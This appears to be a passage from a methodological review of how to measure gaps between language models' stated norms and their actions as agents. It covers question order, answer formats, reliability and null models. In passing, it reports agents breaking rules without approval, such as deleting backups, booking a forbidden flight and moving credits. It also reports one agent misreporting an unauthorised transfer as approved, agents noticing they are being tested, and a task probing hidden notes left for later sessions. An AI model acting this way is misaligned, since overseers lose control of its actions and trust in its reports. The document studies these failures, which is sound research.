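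There is little evidence on how often a norm question would lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in 1,680 in which the model clearly mentioned being evaluated, and 10 of those were scored as having no shortcut. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The tasks were designed to look like ordinary work and included no norm question, so the rate could be much higher when one comes first. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

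### When the norm question comes afterwards

If the question comes after the episode, the model may defend what it did. If it has deleted the backup and now says that the deletion was permitted, the apparent gap between its stated norm and its behavior disappears, even if it would have said "no" in a fresh conversation. The model may also admit fault, which could widen the gap. For example, a model that usually gives mixed answers about backups might say after deleting one that it should have asked.

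The clearest evidence that a model's own output can change its later answers comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people write an essay against their own view and then often move towards the position they argued for. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four seven-point questions. Before the ratings, the researchers told it that rating Putin was an unrelated task and asked it not to base its answers on the essay.

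The ratings still moved strongly toward the essay's position. A second study of 900 runs varied whether GPT-4o could nominally choose which essay to write. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating, measured in standard deviations of all the ratings.

| Essay | Told which essay to write | Nominally free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

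Lehr and colleagues emphasise that the shift was larger when the model was given a choice. In people, this pattern is typical of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own attitudes. They also had another model rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. But most of the shift didn't depend on choice. Without one, the shift was still about three quarters as large in both directions, measured against the unrelated essay.

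In a published letter, Cummins and colleagues attributed the results to "context window effects", meaning that favorable text earlier in a conversation makes later text more favorable. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation and say new data support their own. They also say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. The large effect without a choice fits the critics' explanation, as Lehr and colleagues partly acknowledge in the original paper. The extra effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but the prompts that offered a choice were also worded differently, which may have had its own effect.

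The later answer shifts under either explanation, so the dispute matters less for a gap study than for psychology, but it does affect which control the study needs. If any favorable text in the context shifts the answer, a record of another agent's deletion should shift it as much as a record of the model's own, whereas the model's own deletion should have a larger effect if a sense of having chosen the action matters.

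Lehr and colleagues' description of their effects as enormous by human standards is misleading, because their measure divides the shift in ratings by the spread of ratings within each condition. In people, this spread includes differences between individuals, while GPT-4o's is only the variation between runs of one model, and a smaller spread makes the same shift look larger.

The effect may also depend on the model and the setting. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 play the participants in three classic experiments on attitude change. Without extra instructions, the simulated participants didn't change their attitudes in any condition. Their attitudes changed only after the researchers added reasoning steps based on a psychological theory, such as looking for conflicts between beliefs and behavior, and adjusted the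 simulation by hand. This result contrasts with the GPT-4o result but isn't a failed replication of it, because Gemma 2 was playing invented people with their own biographies.

Writing an essay for or against a politician is still quite different from breaking a rule as an agent. Jiang and Tang provide evidence from agents, though it concerns reasoning during the task. In the Tokyo example, the agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and then wrote that it had to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgency, it also found no suitable train, but refused. If the software keeps this reasoning, the context for a later norm question will include the model's own argument for breaking the rule.

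Jiang and Tang used GPT-4o to score, from 0 to 5, how strongly each agent's reasoning acknowledged the rule and argued for overriding it. Among the ordinary agents, scores ranged from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o itself, which scored 4.8 when it checked its own plan first. These scores don't show that the stated norm changed. Each model has only one score per condition, with no comparison between low and high pressure, and the judge may have recognised arguments like its own most easily. More importantly, an exception leaves the general rule in place, so the agent that booked the flight might still say that the policy forbids flying.

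Wang and Koch's results suggest that an argument for a small exception to a rule could shift a norm answer more easily than an argument for dropping the rule. In another of their experiments, models read arguments for positions at varying distances from their own ratings. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards positions at most two points away, but only 7–24% of the way towards positions four or more points away. Factual questions didn't show this pattern. The experimenters supplied these arguments, however, and a model might respond differently to one it had written during a task.

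A model can also remove the conflict by misdescribing its action. In the tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, one Gemini 3 Flash agent moved credits without authorisation and reported a "finance-approved credit transfer". If a researcher had then asked whether agents may transfer credits without approval, the agent could have said "no" and appeared consistent with its own account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches between action and report don't by themselves establish deliberate deception. Because of these mismatches, researchers need to score the action from the log file, not from the agent's summary.

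A researcher who asks the norm question after the episode has to choose between a general question ("May an agent delete a backup without approval?") and one about the episode ("Was it permissible to delete that backup?"). The answers can differ without contradiction, because the episode may have revealed relevant facts, such as that a newer backup existed. A changed answer after the episode could therefore be a correct response to new information. To distinguish this from the model justifying its own action, the researcher has to give the same facts to a model that hasn't taken that action.

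### A design that would separate the effects

No published study appears to have randomised whether the norm question comes before an agentic episode, after it or in a separate context. Reblitz-Richardson's design uses separate calls for judgement and action, which prevents carry-over between them but leaves its size unmeasured.

Survey experiments with models offer a partial precedent. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as American homeowners and renters about affordable housing near their homes. In one experiment, the main questions came either first or after the ten questions that opened the original survey, a set of true-or-false housing questions, or both sets. They also varied whether a nearby project or a distant one came first.

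The main measure was how much more support fell among owners than among renters, on a four-point scale, when the project moved closer. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this was −0.242, close to the −0.285 in the human survey, but changing which project came first shifted it by 0.367. With equal numbers in both orders, that corresponds to about −0.06 when the nearby project came first and −0.43 when the distant one did. Using only one order would have shown either almost no difference between owners and renters or one nearly twice the average.

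For the backup case, the researcher would randomly assign runs to seven conditions, each starting in a new context.

| Condition | What the context contains, in order |
|---|---|
| Norm question alone | Norm question |
| Episode alone | Episode |
| Norm question first | Norm question, then episode |
| Neutral question first | Neutral question, then episode |
| Norm question last | Episode, then norm question |
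| Unrelated task first | Unrelated episode, then norm question |
| Another agent's episode first | Record of a backup episode by another agent, then norm question |

The effect of the norm question on the action is the difference in deletion rates between "norm question first" and "neutral question first". "Episode alone" would be a less informative baseline, because any question before a task might make the agent more careful or make the situation look artificial.

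The episode's effect on the answer is the difference between the answers in the "norm question last" and "unrelated task first" conditions. Both put the question after a long record of tool use, so length alone can't explain a difference. The record of another agent's episode contains the same facts as the model's own, including any newer copy. If the model answers differently after these two records, having taken the action matters. If it doesn't, the facts or the general tone of the record are probably enough to explain the episode's effect.

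The order could change the reported gap a great deal. Suppose that when the question and the episode are in separate contexts, the model says "no" 70% of the time and deletes the backup 40% of the time. In this example, when the question comes first, the model deletes the backup in 10% of the runs in which it said "no" and 50% of the runs in which it said "yes". When the question comes last, it says "no" after 30% of the episodes in which it deleted the backup and about 63% of the others.

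| Where the norm question comes | Says "no" | Deletes | Says "no" and deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate context | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Before the episode | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| After the episode | 50% | 40% | 12% |

These figures are invented, but they show how three careful studies of the same model could report gaps of 28%, 7% and 12%. The 28% comes from multiplying the two rates, because an answer and an action in separate contexts are independent draws. It best describes the gap for a deployed agent that nobody has just asked about backups. The 7% would be right for an agent that always answers such a question before it starts work.

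The researcher can also learn whether the answer changes the action without inserting answers as Armstrong did. If the model answers with a single word and the prompt is identical in every run, chance alone determines whether it says "yes" or "no", so comparing the deletion rates after the two answers is a randomised experiment. This fails if the model almost always says "no", and the researcher would then have to insert the rare answer. It also fails if the question comes after the episode and the researcher compares answers between runs with and without a deletion, because those runs may also differ in many earlier steps.

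Armstrong's result suggests that even the word "yes" or "no" can affect later answers, so the obvious answer should be "yes" for half of the neutral questions and "no" for the other half, or it should match the norm question's usual answer. The neutral questions should also be about backups, for instance whether a full backup usually takes more space than a partial one. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the norm with the effect of mentioning backups. A further condition could ask a norm question about something else, such as sending email in a user's name. If this reduced deletions as much as the norm question about backups did, a general sense of being tested would explain the reduction better than a reminder of the specific rule.

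Separate contexts also require separate workspaces, because a file left by one session would carry information into a call that was supposed to start fresh. One task in *Instrumental Choices* tested whether agents would leave hidden notes for later sessions.

The design needs many more runs than the Gemini follow-up had. At the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 130 episodes in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deletions from 38% after a neutral question to 22% after a norm question. Rarer violations would require far more episodes. If agents broke the rule in only 5% of episodes, close to the overall rate in *Instrumental Choices*, she would need about 900 per condition to detect a halving of that rate.

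## Is there one stable norm behind the different answers?

Suppose a model rates deleting a backup without approval as wrong in 80% of its replies, answers "no" in 60% of forced choices, and forbids the deletion in 40% of free-text replies. A researcher has asked often enough that chance can't explain the differences. She has to decide what the three figures measure before she can say how far the model's actions depart from its norm.

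On a *one-norm view*, the model has one standard about backups, and each answer format measures it with some error. A researcher can average the answers across formats and compare the result with the model's actions. On a *separate-measures view*, rating an act, choosing between acts and giving advice are different tasks, and a model can be consistent in each without the three agreeing. The average would then describe none of them, and she would have to report the gap between answers and actions separately for each format. On a *constructed-answer view*, the model had no standard before the prompt, and the prompt produces the answer. She has then measured a difference between replies to different prompts, and it would be a mistake to call that a failure to follow a norm.

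The views also differ on what counts as error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing and have the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Under that rule, rewording a yes-or-no question can add error, but the difference between a rating and a free-text reply doesn't count as error. The one-norm view depends on a looser rule that treats formats as interchangeable too.

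### The case for one order of preference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent preferences behind their varying answers. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an outcome $x$ varies from draw to draw around a fixed mean $m_x$ with variance $v_x$:

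$$\Pr(\text{chooses }x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it chooses $x$ half the time. A model with a fixed order of preference can therefore still give inconsistent answers about two similar outcomes.

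This description fitted larger models better. Their choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. The preference order also partly held in free-text answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

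The low rate of cycles is good evidence that models answer consistently within forced choice. It is weak evidence about other formats, because a rating scale could produce a different order that also has few cycles. The open questions are a better test of the one-norm view, and models chose something other than their supposed favorite in up to 40% of those answers.

### What happens when "no preference" is an option

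*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison. Khan et al. conclude that model outputs are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

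The result doesn't settle the matter, because a slight preference would also disappear once a neutral option is available. The neutral answer could be something the model learned to say about human lives, and Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny such preferences if asked outright. A slight preference could also produce a rate of ten to one, because the rate comes from a curve in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If the number barely affects the model's choices, the curve is nearly flat, and it takes many extra lives to offset even a small lean towards one country. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure directly.

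In broader experiments, they gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the direction of the answer scale, or whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That comparison makes the shifts sound larger than they are, because national averages don't differ much. If one answer in three moves by one step on a four-point scale, the shift is about 0.11.

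In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, for cover letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Anyone who claims that the prompt constructs every answer has to explain why some answers hardly change. Khan and colleagues don't make that claim, and they caution that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

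*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) offers a different kind of evidence for construction. Six models answered a 57-item values questionnaire 300 times with each of several prompts. People who value independence also tend to value excitement and to care less about conformity. The models' answers didn't show this pattern with the ordinary instructions, but they closely matched it when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

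So a prompt can construct a set of values. But the human pattern consists of correlations between respondents, and repeated runs of one model under identical instructions may vary too little to show such correlations. The missing pattern is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no values of its own when it isn't assigned a character.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situation

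*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared answer formats on the same situations. It tested 35 open-weight configurations, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 not, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

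To test whether ratings predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each pair of responses as 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the one it had rated lower, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.5. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable replies for an estimate, and 10 of those met all the criteria for a reliable effect, with a median score of 0.73. A model with a score of 0.73 chose the lower-rated response in at most 27% of pairs, and in fewer if there were ties.

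The count of ten out of 17 understates how consistent the models were. The other seven configurations also had positive, statistically significant effects and scored above chance in all four collections, but they seem to have had too few valid replies in at least one collection. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that something carries over from ratings to choices.

Free answers agree less with ratings and choices than those two formats agree with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues summarised the answers in each format as a ranking of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and correlated the rankings within each configuration. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. They treat these figures as exploratory because no configuration had enough scorable text in all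 four collections.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, whereas a free answer is a new text that another model has to label. The main scorer detected no value in almost half of the free answers, and three human annotators who labelled a sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). The true correlation could therefore be higher than the measured 0.43, but how much higher is unknown.

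Chetvergov and colleagues also had each model choose between its own free answer and the prewritten responses. All 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answer. The median score was 0.79, where 1 means the model's own answer won every comparison in both orders. This shows that what the models wrote was consistent with what they chose, but the same value may not have guided both. The free answers explain what to do and why, while many of the prewritten responses only state an action, so a model may prefer its own answer because it fits the situation better.

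Option position had a statistically significant effect in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten favored the first option and eight the second, with the share of first-option choices ranging from 39% to 66%. With thousands of comparisons per configuration, even small biases are statistically significant.

Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports claims about each format but not about one set of values across all of them, which is close to the separate-measures view. That conclusion may not extend to clear norms. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that the study used only the 680 ambiguous situations in MoralChoice and left out the 687 with a clearly preferable action. Answers can more easily differ between formats when the considerations are closely balanced.

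### How much of a difference between models survives a new instrument?

Published studies of model preferences disagree about how coherent those preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, while a later study by Mikaelson and others found them in only 10.4% of model-category combinations. Hung (2026) points out in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that it is hard to tell why the studies disagree, because they used different models, outcomes and instruments. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the instrument.

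The method is generalisability theory, which treats a score as one sample from all the measurements a researcher might have made. Facets are the conditions that could have been different, such as the instrument or the repetition. The analysis estimates how much each facet and combination of facets contributes to the variance in the scores.

Hung gave eight models five instruments covering 15 outcomes related to AI welfare, such as shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, and repeated everything five times. In one instrument the model made a forced choice, and in another it predicted its own choice. Two offered the model points with an increasingly severe downside, described in numbers or in words, and recorded when it stopped accepting. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes. Because the units differed, Hung standardised the scores within each pairing of model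 and instrument, so the analysis covers how each model ranks the outcomes, not the overall strength of its preferences.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | An order of the outcomes common to all models and instruments |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Changes in that order that an instrument produces in every model |
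| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's own departures from the common order, whatever the instrument |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | A model's own departures that depend on the instrument |
| Repetition | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between repeats |

Apart from the noise between repeats, only the two rows for a model's own departures capture how one model's ordering differs from another's. They sum to 0.2242, and 87.6% of that depends on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, noise raised this share above 36.5% in only 5% of simulations.

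The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in a model's measured ordering that would recur with new instruments and new repeats. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, it is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i\,n_r}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the model-and-outcome variance, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the variance from all three together and $\sigma^2_e$ the variance between repeats. Five instruments and five repeats give

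$$G=\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.0393+0.0131}\approx 0.348$$

A single answer from one instrument gives a coefficient of 0.051. With five repeats, a study would need about 38 instruments to reach 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.516. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) similarly argues that if different prompts rank models differently on measurements of their internal states, adding prompts can fix the comparison but adding test items can't.

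These figures are evidence against the simplest one-norm view, which implies that a few formats should agree once the noise is averaged out. Averaged over the models, the forced choices and the predicted choices ranked outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two versions with points also ranked them similarly to each other (0.86). But the forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the numerical version and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that the negative correlation might come from a reversed scale.

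Agreement among similar instruments fits the separate-measures view, but a model could also be constructing similar answers because the prompts are similar. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to show that answers to an instrument predict something other than themselves, such as behavior. Hung planned a behavioral instrument but did not build it.

The study has serious limits as evidence about norms. It concerns welfare preferences, and a model could be unsure how it ranks shutdown against loss of memory while being quite sure that it shouldn't delete someone's files. The instruments also differ from each other more than a yes-or-no question differs from a rating of wrongness. The main analysis leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 because they had too many missing scores, so the 87.6% figure covers five models. A single author did the work in a short research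 sprint, although removing any one model or instrument left the share between 78% and 93%.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety benchmarks, varying the benchmark and the scaffold (the code that runs the model). Its coefficient was 0.251, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so we can't tell from this result whether safety scores are more reliable than welfare preferences.

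*GYROval*, by contrast, found stable differences between models. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 forced choices between cultural values, and the models kept roughly the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. None of these changes altered the answer format, so the result is compatible with Hung's. Position bias may also partly explain it. The options always came in the same order, and the second option was the one that counted towards the score in 91.5% of the cases where the audit could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high under every condition, whatever its values.

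### Why unanimous answers can have low reliability

A reliability coefficient for differences between models can be close to zero even when every model gives the same answer. In an invented example, a researcher asks five models about two norms, 25 times each. The reliability is the variance between the models' true shares of "no" answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance.

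| Action without approval | True share of "no" in the five models | Reliability of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records | 97%, 98%, 98%, 99%, 99% | 0.09 |
| Deleting an old backup | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.94 |

The answers about the hospital records are far more predictable than those about the old backup, but the researcher can't tell which model is strictest about the records because 25 replies are too few to distinguish 97% from 99%. She can easily rank the models on the old backup, although several of them often give contradictory answers.

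Hung's data contain both kinds of low reliability. The models gave similar ranks to running as parallel instances, so there was little difference to detect, and the coefficient was 0.255. They differed a great deal on deletion of a model's weights, but those differences changed with the instrument, and the coefficient was 0. The coefficient for human oversight, the outcome closest to a safety norm, was 0.894, which is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 15 estimates.

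The same variances give a coefficient of about 0.71 for the models' average ordering of the outcomes. This is twice the coefficient for differences between models, though the two pairs of near-identical instruments probably inflate the 0.71. Hung's data are therefore better evidence of what these models have in common than of how they differ. But similarity between models can't explain the whole result, because the variance that depends on model, instrument and outcome together (0.1963) is slightly larger than the variance of the common order (0.1883).

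Differences between models may become harder to measure as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports similar value profiles in American and Chinese models. If models converge while the noise stays the same, the measured differences between them become less reliable, even if each model's norms are perfectly stable.

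The kind of reliability a gap study needs depends on its question. A researcher testing whether one model breaks a rule it states needs to know that the model does answer "no", and 98% is good evidence of that within the format she used. If she is testing whether models that state a rule more firmly also obey it more often, she needs to measure the differences between models reliably, because unreliable measurements weaken any correlation with the models' actions.

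Neither kind protects her from an instrument that shifts every model in the same direction. If all five models answer "no" in a forced choice but would allow the deletion in free text, the differences between them may be equally reliable in both formats. In Hung's study, such shared shifts account for 29.7% of the variance, more than any other source except repetition, but the coefficient of 0.348 doesn't include them. In a gap study, such a shift would change the apparent gap for every model.

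## How large a gap could unstable norm answers produce on their own?

Suppose a model's answers and actions on each norm come from the same disposition, so there is no real gap between what it says and what it does. If it calls deleting a backup forbidden under 70% of equivalent wordings, it also leaves the backup alone in 70% of its agentic episodes. A researcher who asks once and watches once will still sometimes see it call the deletion forbidden and then delete the backup. This hypothetical model is a null model, and an apparent gap no larger than the one it produces could be noise.

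### A model that acts exactly as it speaks

Let $p$ be the probability that the model calls an act forbidden under a randomly chosen equivalent wording. The action is another independent draw from the same disposition, so the model refrains with probability $p$ and does the act with probability $1-p$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{says forbidden, does it})=p(1-p)$$

If the researcher asks the model twice instead, it can say "forbidden" and then "allowed", or the reverse, so the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The rate of "says forbidden, does it" is therefore half the rate at which the two answers differ. This also holds for averages over many norms, so she doesn't need to know $p$ for any single norm. For the backup, the two answers differ 42% of the time, so under the null model the language model says "no" and deletes it anyway in 21% of cases.

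Survey statisticians have used the same model since 1964, when Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker assumed that each respondent has their own probability $p$ of answering "yes". They estimated the average of $p(1-p)$ by interviewing people again and halving the share of answers that changed, as Biemer (2004) explains in *Simple Response Variance*. Biemer warns that the two interviews are seldom independent, partly because people remember what they said. A language model asked in a separate call has no memory of its earlier answer, so it meets the independence assumption more easily. It could still misread the question in the same way both times, and the flip rate would not reveal that.

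In a larger example, the researcher has 100 norms. For 80 clear ones $p$ is 0.98, and for 20 unclear ones it is 0.6. The flip rate is

$$0.8\times2(0.98)(0.02)+0.2\times2(0.6)(0.4)=12.7\%$$

The null model would therefore produce contradictions on 6.4% of the norms, and three quarters of those contradictions would come from the 20 unclear norms. In a study of this size, with one answer and one action per norm, the count would usually fall between 2 and 11 by chance, so even ten contradictions would be weak evidence of a gap.

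Under the null model, saying "forbidden" and still doing the act can happen in at most 25% of cases, because $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p=0.5$. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports a rate of this kind for open-weight models, based on how often a model recognised a harm (at least 4 out of 5 on identifying it) but still gave harmful guidance (at least 3 out of 5). The rate was 4% for trafficking, 13–14% for corruption, environmental harm and elections, 39% for labor abuses, 53% for science fraud and 79% for surveillance.

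The last three rates are above the ceiling, and so are their 95% intervals, the lowest of which starts at 29%. Random draws from a single disposition can't explain them, but a systematic difference between the two measurements still could. A question about harm differs from a request for a surveillance design in much more than wording, and a guidance score of 3 may include partial help. Noise could account for the four lower rates if two askings disagreed on between 8% and 28% of cases.

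### Choosing norms by a single answer

A researcher may want to test only the norms that the model endorses. If she asks about each of the 100 norms once and keeps those the model calls forbidden, she keeps 90.4 on average, of which 78.4 are clear and 12 are unclear. If she asked again, the model would call 7.0% of these "allowed". Under the null model, the agent would also violate 7.0% of them.

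She can screen more strictly by requiring several answers of "forbidden", each to a different wording.

| Agreeing answers required | Norms that pass | Unclear norms among them | Would fail one more asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4 | 12.0 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 84.0 | 7.2 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 79.6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 73.9 | 1.6 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65.5 | 0.1 | 2.1% |

Requiring five agreeing answers removes most of the unclear norms. Requiring ten helps little more, because the remaining failures come almost entirely from the clear norms. It also excludes about 15 of the 80 clear norms by chance.

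The null model may understate the gap that unstable answers could produce, because an agent might break an unclear norm much more often than 40% of the time. In the worst case, it would violate every unclear norm that passed. If each norm is asked about once, that is 12 of the 90.4 norms that pass, so the unclear norms could explain at most 13.3 points of the gap. If the clear norms failed at their 2% rate, they would add 1.7 points. If the agent violated 30% of the norms it had endorsed, at least half of those violations would therefore concern norms that the model states under 98% of wordings. If passing required five agreeing answers, the unclear norms could explain only 2.1 points.

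These figures depend on how the instability is distributed. A flip rate of 12.7% could also come from 100 norms that all have a $p$ of about 0.93. Screening would not help then, because the norms that passed would be no more stable than the ones that failed, and 6.8% of them would fail if she asked again, no matter how many answers she had required. The measured flip rates are closer to the uneven case, since they differ widely between kinds of dilemma.

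The answers also have to come from different wordings. Suppose a $p$ of 0.6 means that the model always says "forbidden" under six of every ten wordings and "allowed" under the other four. If the researcher repeats one wording five times, she gets five identical answers, and on average 12 of the 20 unclear norms still pass.

Selecting scenarios by the model's actions creates a similar problem. Reblitz-Richardson keeps a scenario if the judgement is stable and the agent breaks the norm in 15–85% of 32 runs, or in more than 85% when the model has judged that the norm should be kept. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that a scenario with a true violation rate of 10% would get into the 15–85% range by chance about one time in five, with an observed rate of at least 16% (5 of 32 runs). Reblitz-Richardson therefore warns that the rates on the selected scenarios don't describe the whole set.

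### Three ways to count a gap

Noise doesn't always make a gap look larger. Its effect depends on which of three measures a study uses:

- The *joint rate* is the share of all cases in which the model says "forbidden" and does the act.
- *Total mismatch* also includes cases in which it says "allowed" and refrains.
- The *conditional rate* is the share of violations among the cases in which it says "forbidden".

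For the 100 norms, the null model gives a joint rate of 6.4%, a total mismatch of 12.7% and a conditional rate of 7.0%.

Now suppose the gap is real. The model holds every norm in the study without exception, and its agent violates 30% of them. Suppose also that the scoring rule misrecords 10% of the norm answers, regardless of what the agent did.

| Measure | Perfect recording | 10% of answers misrecorded |
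|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | 30% | 27% |
| Total mismatch | 30% | 34% |
| Conditional rate | 30% | 30% |

The joint rate falls because a tenth of the violations are now paired with a recorded "allowed" and no longer count. Total mismatch loses the same 3 points but gains 7, because a tenth of the 70% of cases in which the agent behaved well now look like inconsistencies. The conditional rate stays at 30% because the errors removed the same proportion of violations and good behavior.

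That protection fails if the errors are related to whether the model violates the norm. If all the misrecorded answers belonged to cases with a violation, the conditional rate would fall to 22%, and if they all belonged to cases without one, it would rise to 33%. The conditional rate can also rise when the study includes acts that the model considers acceptable. Suppose the model holds 80 of 100 norms and violates 30% of them, and it considers the other 20 acts acceptable and does them all. With 10% of answers misrecorded, two of those 20 acts are wrongly counted as violations of endorsed norms, and the conditional rate rises to 32%.

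The conditional rate also has no 25% ceiling. If the model answers "forbidden" 10% of the time for each act in a study, the null model would violate 90% of the norms it had just endorsed, though the joint rate would be only 9%. A study that reports a high conditional rate should therefore also report how often the model answered "forbidden".

Under the null model, judgement and action can differ at most 50% of the time when there are two options. Reblitz-Richardson, Strakhov and Claude found that a model's judgement and action differed in 47.6% of 351 paired choices, counting changes in either direction and drawing each once. If every dilemma offered two options, the null model could match that figure only if nearly every answer was close to a coin toss. More options would make it easier to match, since two random choices among four differ 75% of the time. Without a measured flip rate for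 the judgements alone, we can't tell how much of the 47.6% is noise and how much is a real gap.

Researchers who take many draws also have to decide whether to count single runs or majorities. In the null model, an agent with $p=0.6$ violates the norm in 40% of single runs, but it violates it in most of 32 runs only about 9% of the time. Counting majorities therefore removes much of the noise, but it also hides frequent violations. In Reblitz-Richardson's selected scenarios, the model took the violating action in 38% of runs when its stable judgement favored something else. The gap was 19% when counted by majority, on a slightly different set of scenarios.

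### Noise in a correlation

Some studies report a correlation instead of a rate. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, uses a rank correlation between the values models endorse in the abstract and the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Independent random errors move a correlation towards zero, so they make a model's stated values and choices look less connected than they are.

The correction for this goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, and Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, places it at the origin of classical test theory. If $R$ stands for reliability,

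$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{norm}}\,R_{\text{action}}}$$

This loss is called attenuation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it and notes that adding observations doesn't remove it. A study with 10,000 norms would estimate the attenuated correlation very precisely, but it would still be too low. The researcher has to measure each norm better, for instance by asking about it in more wordings. Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves.

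Attenuation can be severe, as it is for the 100 norms. The variance of a single answer across all of them is $0.904\times0.096=0.0868$, but only 0.0231 of that comes from stable differences between norms. The reliability of one answer is therefore 0.27, even though two askings agree 87% of the time. Biemer shows that this reliability can be estimated by Cohen's kappa between the two askings, which is also 0.27 here. Reliability is low because most answers are "forbidden", which leaves little stable variation to detect, as also happens when models agree almost unanimously.

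In the null model, the true correlation between answers and actions is 1, because the same disposition produces both. Each has a reliability of 0.27, so the observed correlation between one answer and one action per norm is also about 0.27. A researcher could easily read that as proof that a language model's stated norms hardly influence its behavior.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ equivalent measurements:

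$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Averaging the norm answers over five wordings raises their reliability from 0.27 to 0.64. Their correlation with a single action rises only to 0.41, because the action is still just as noisy. Averaging over five actions per norm as well would raise the correlation to 0.64.

The formula also works in reverse. The generalisability coefficient of 0.348 that Hung reports for models' preferences about their own welfare is for five instruments with five repeats each, so for one instrument

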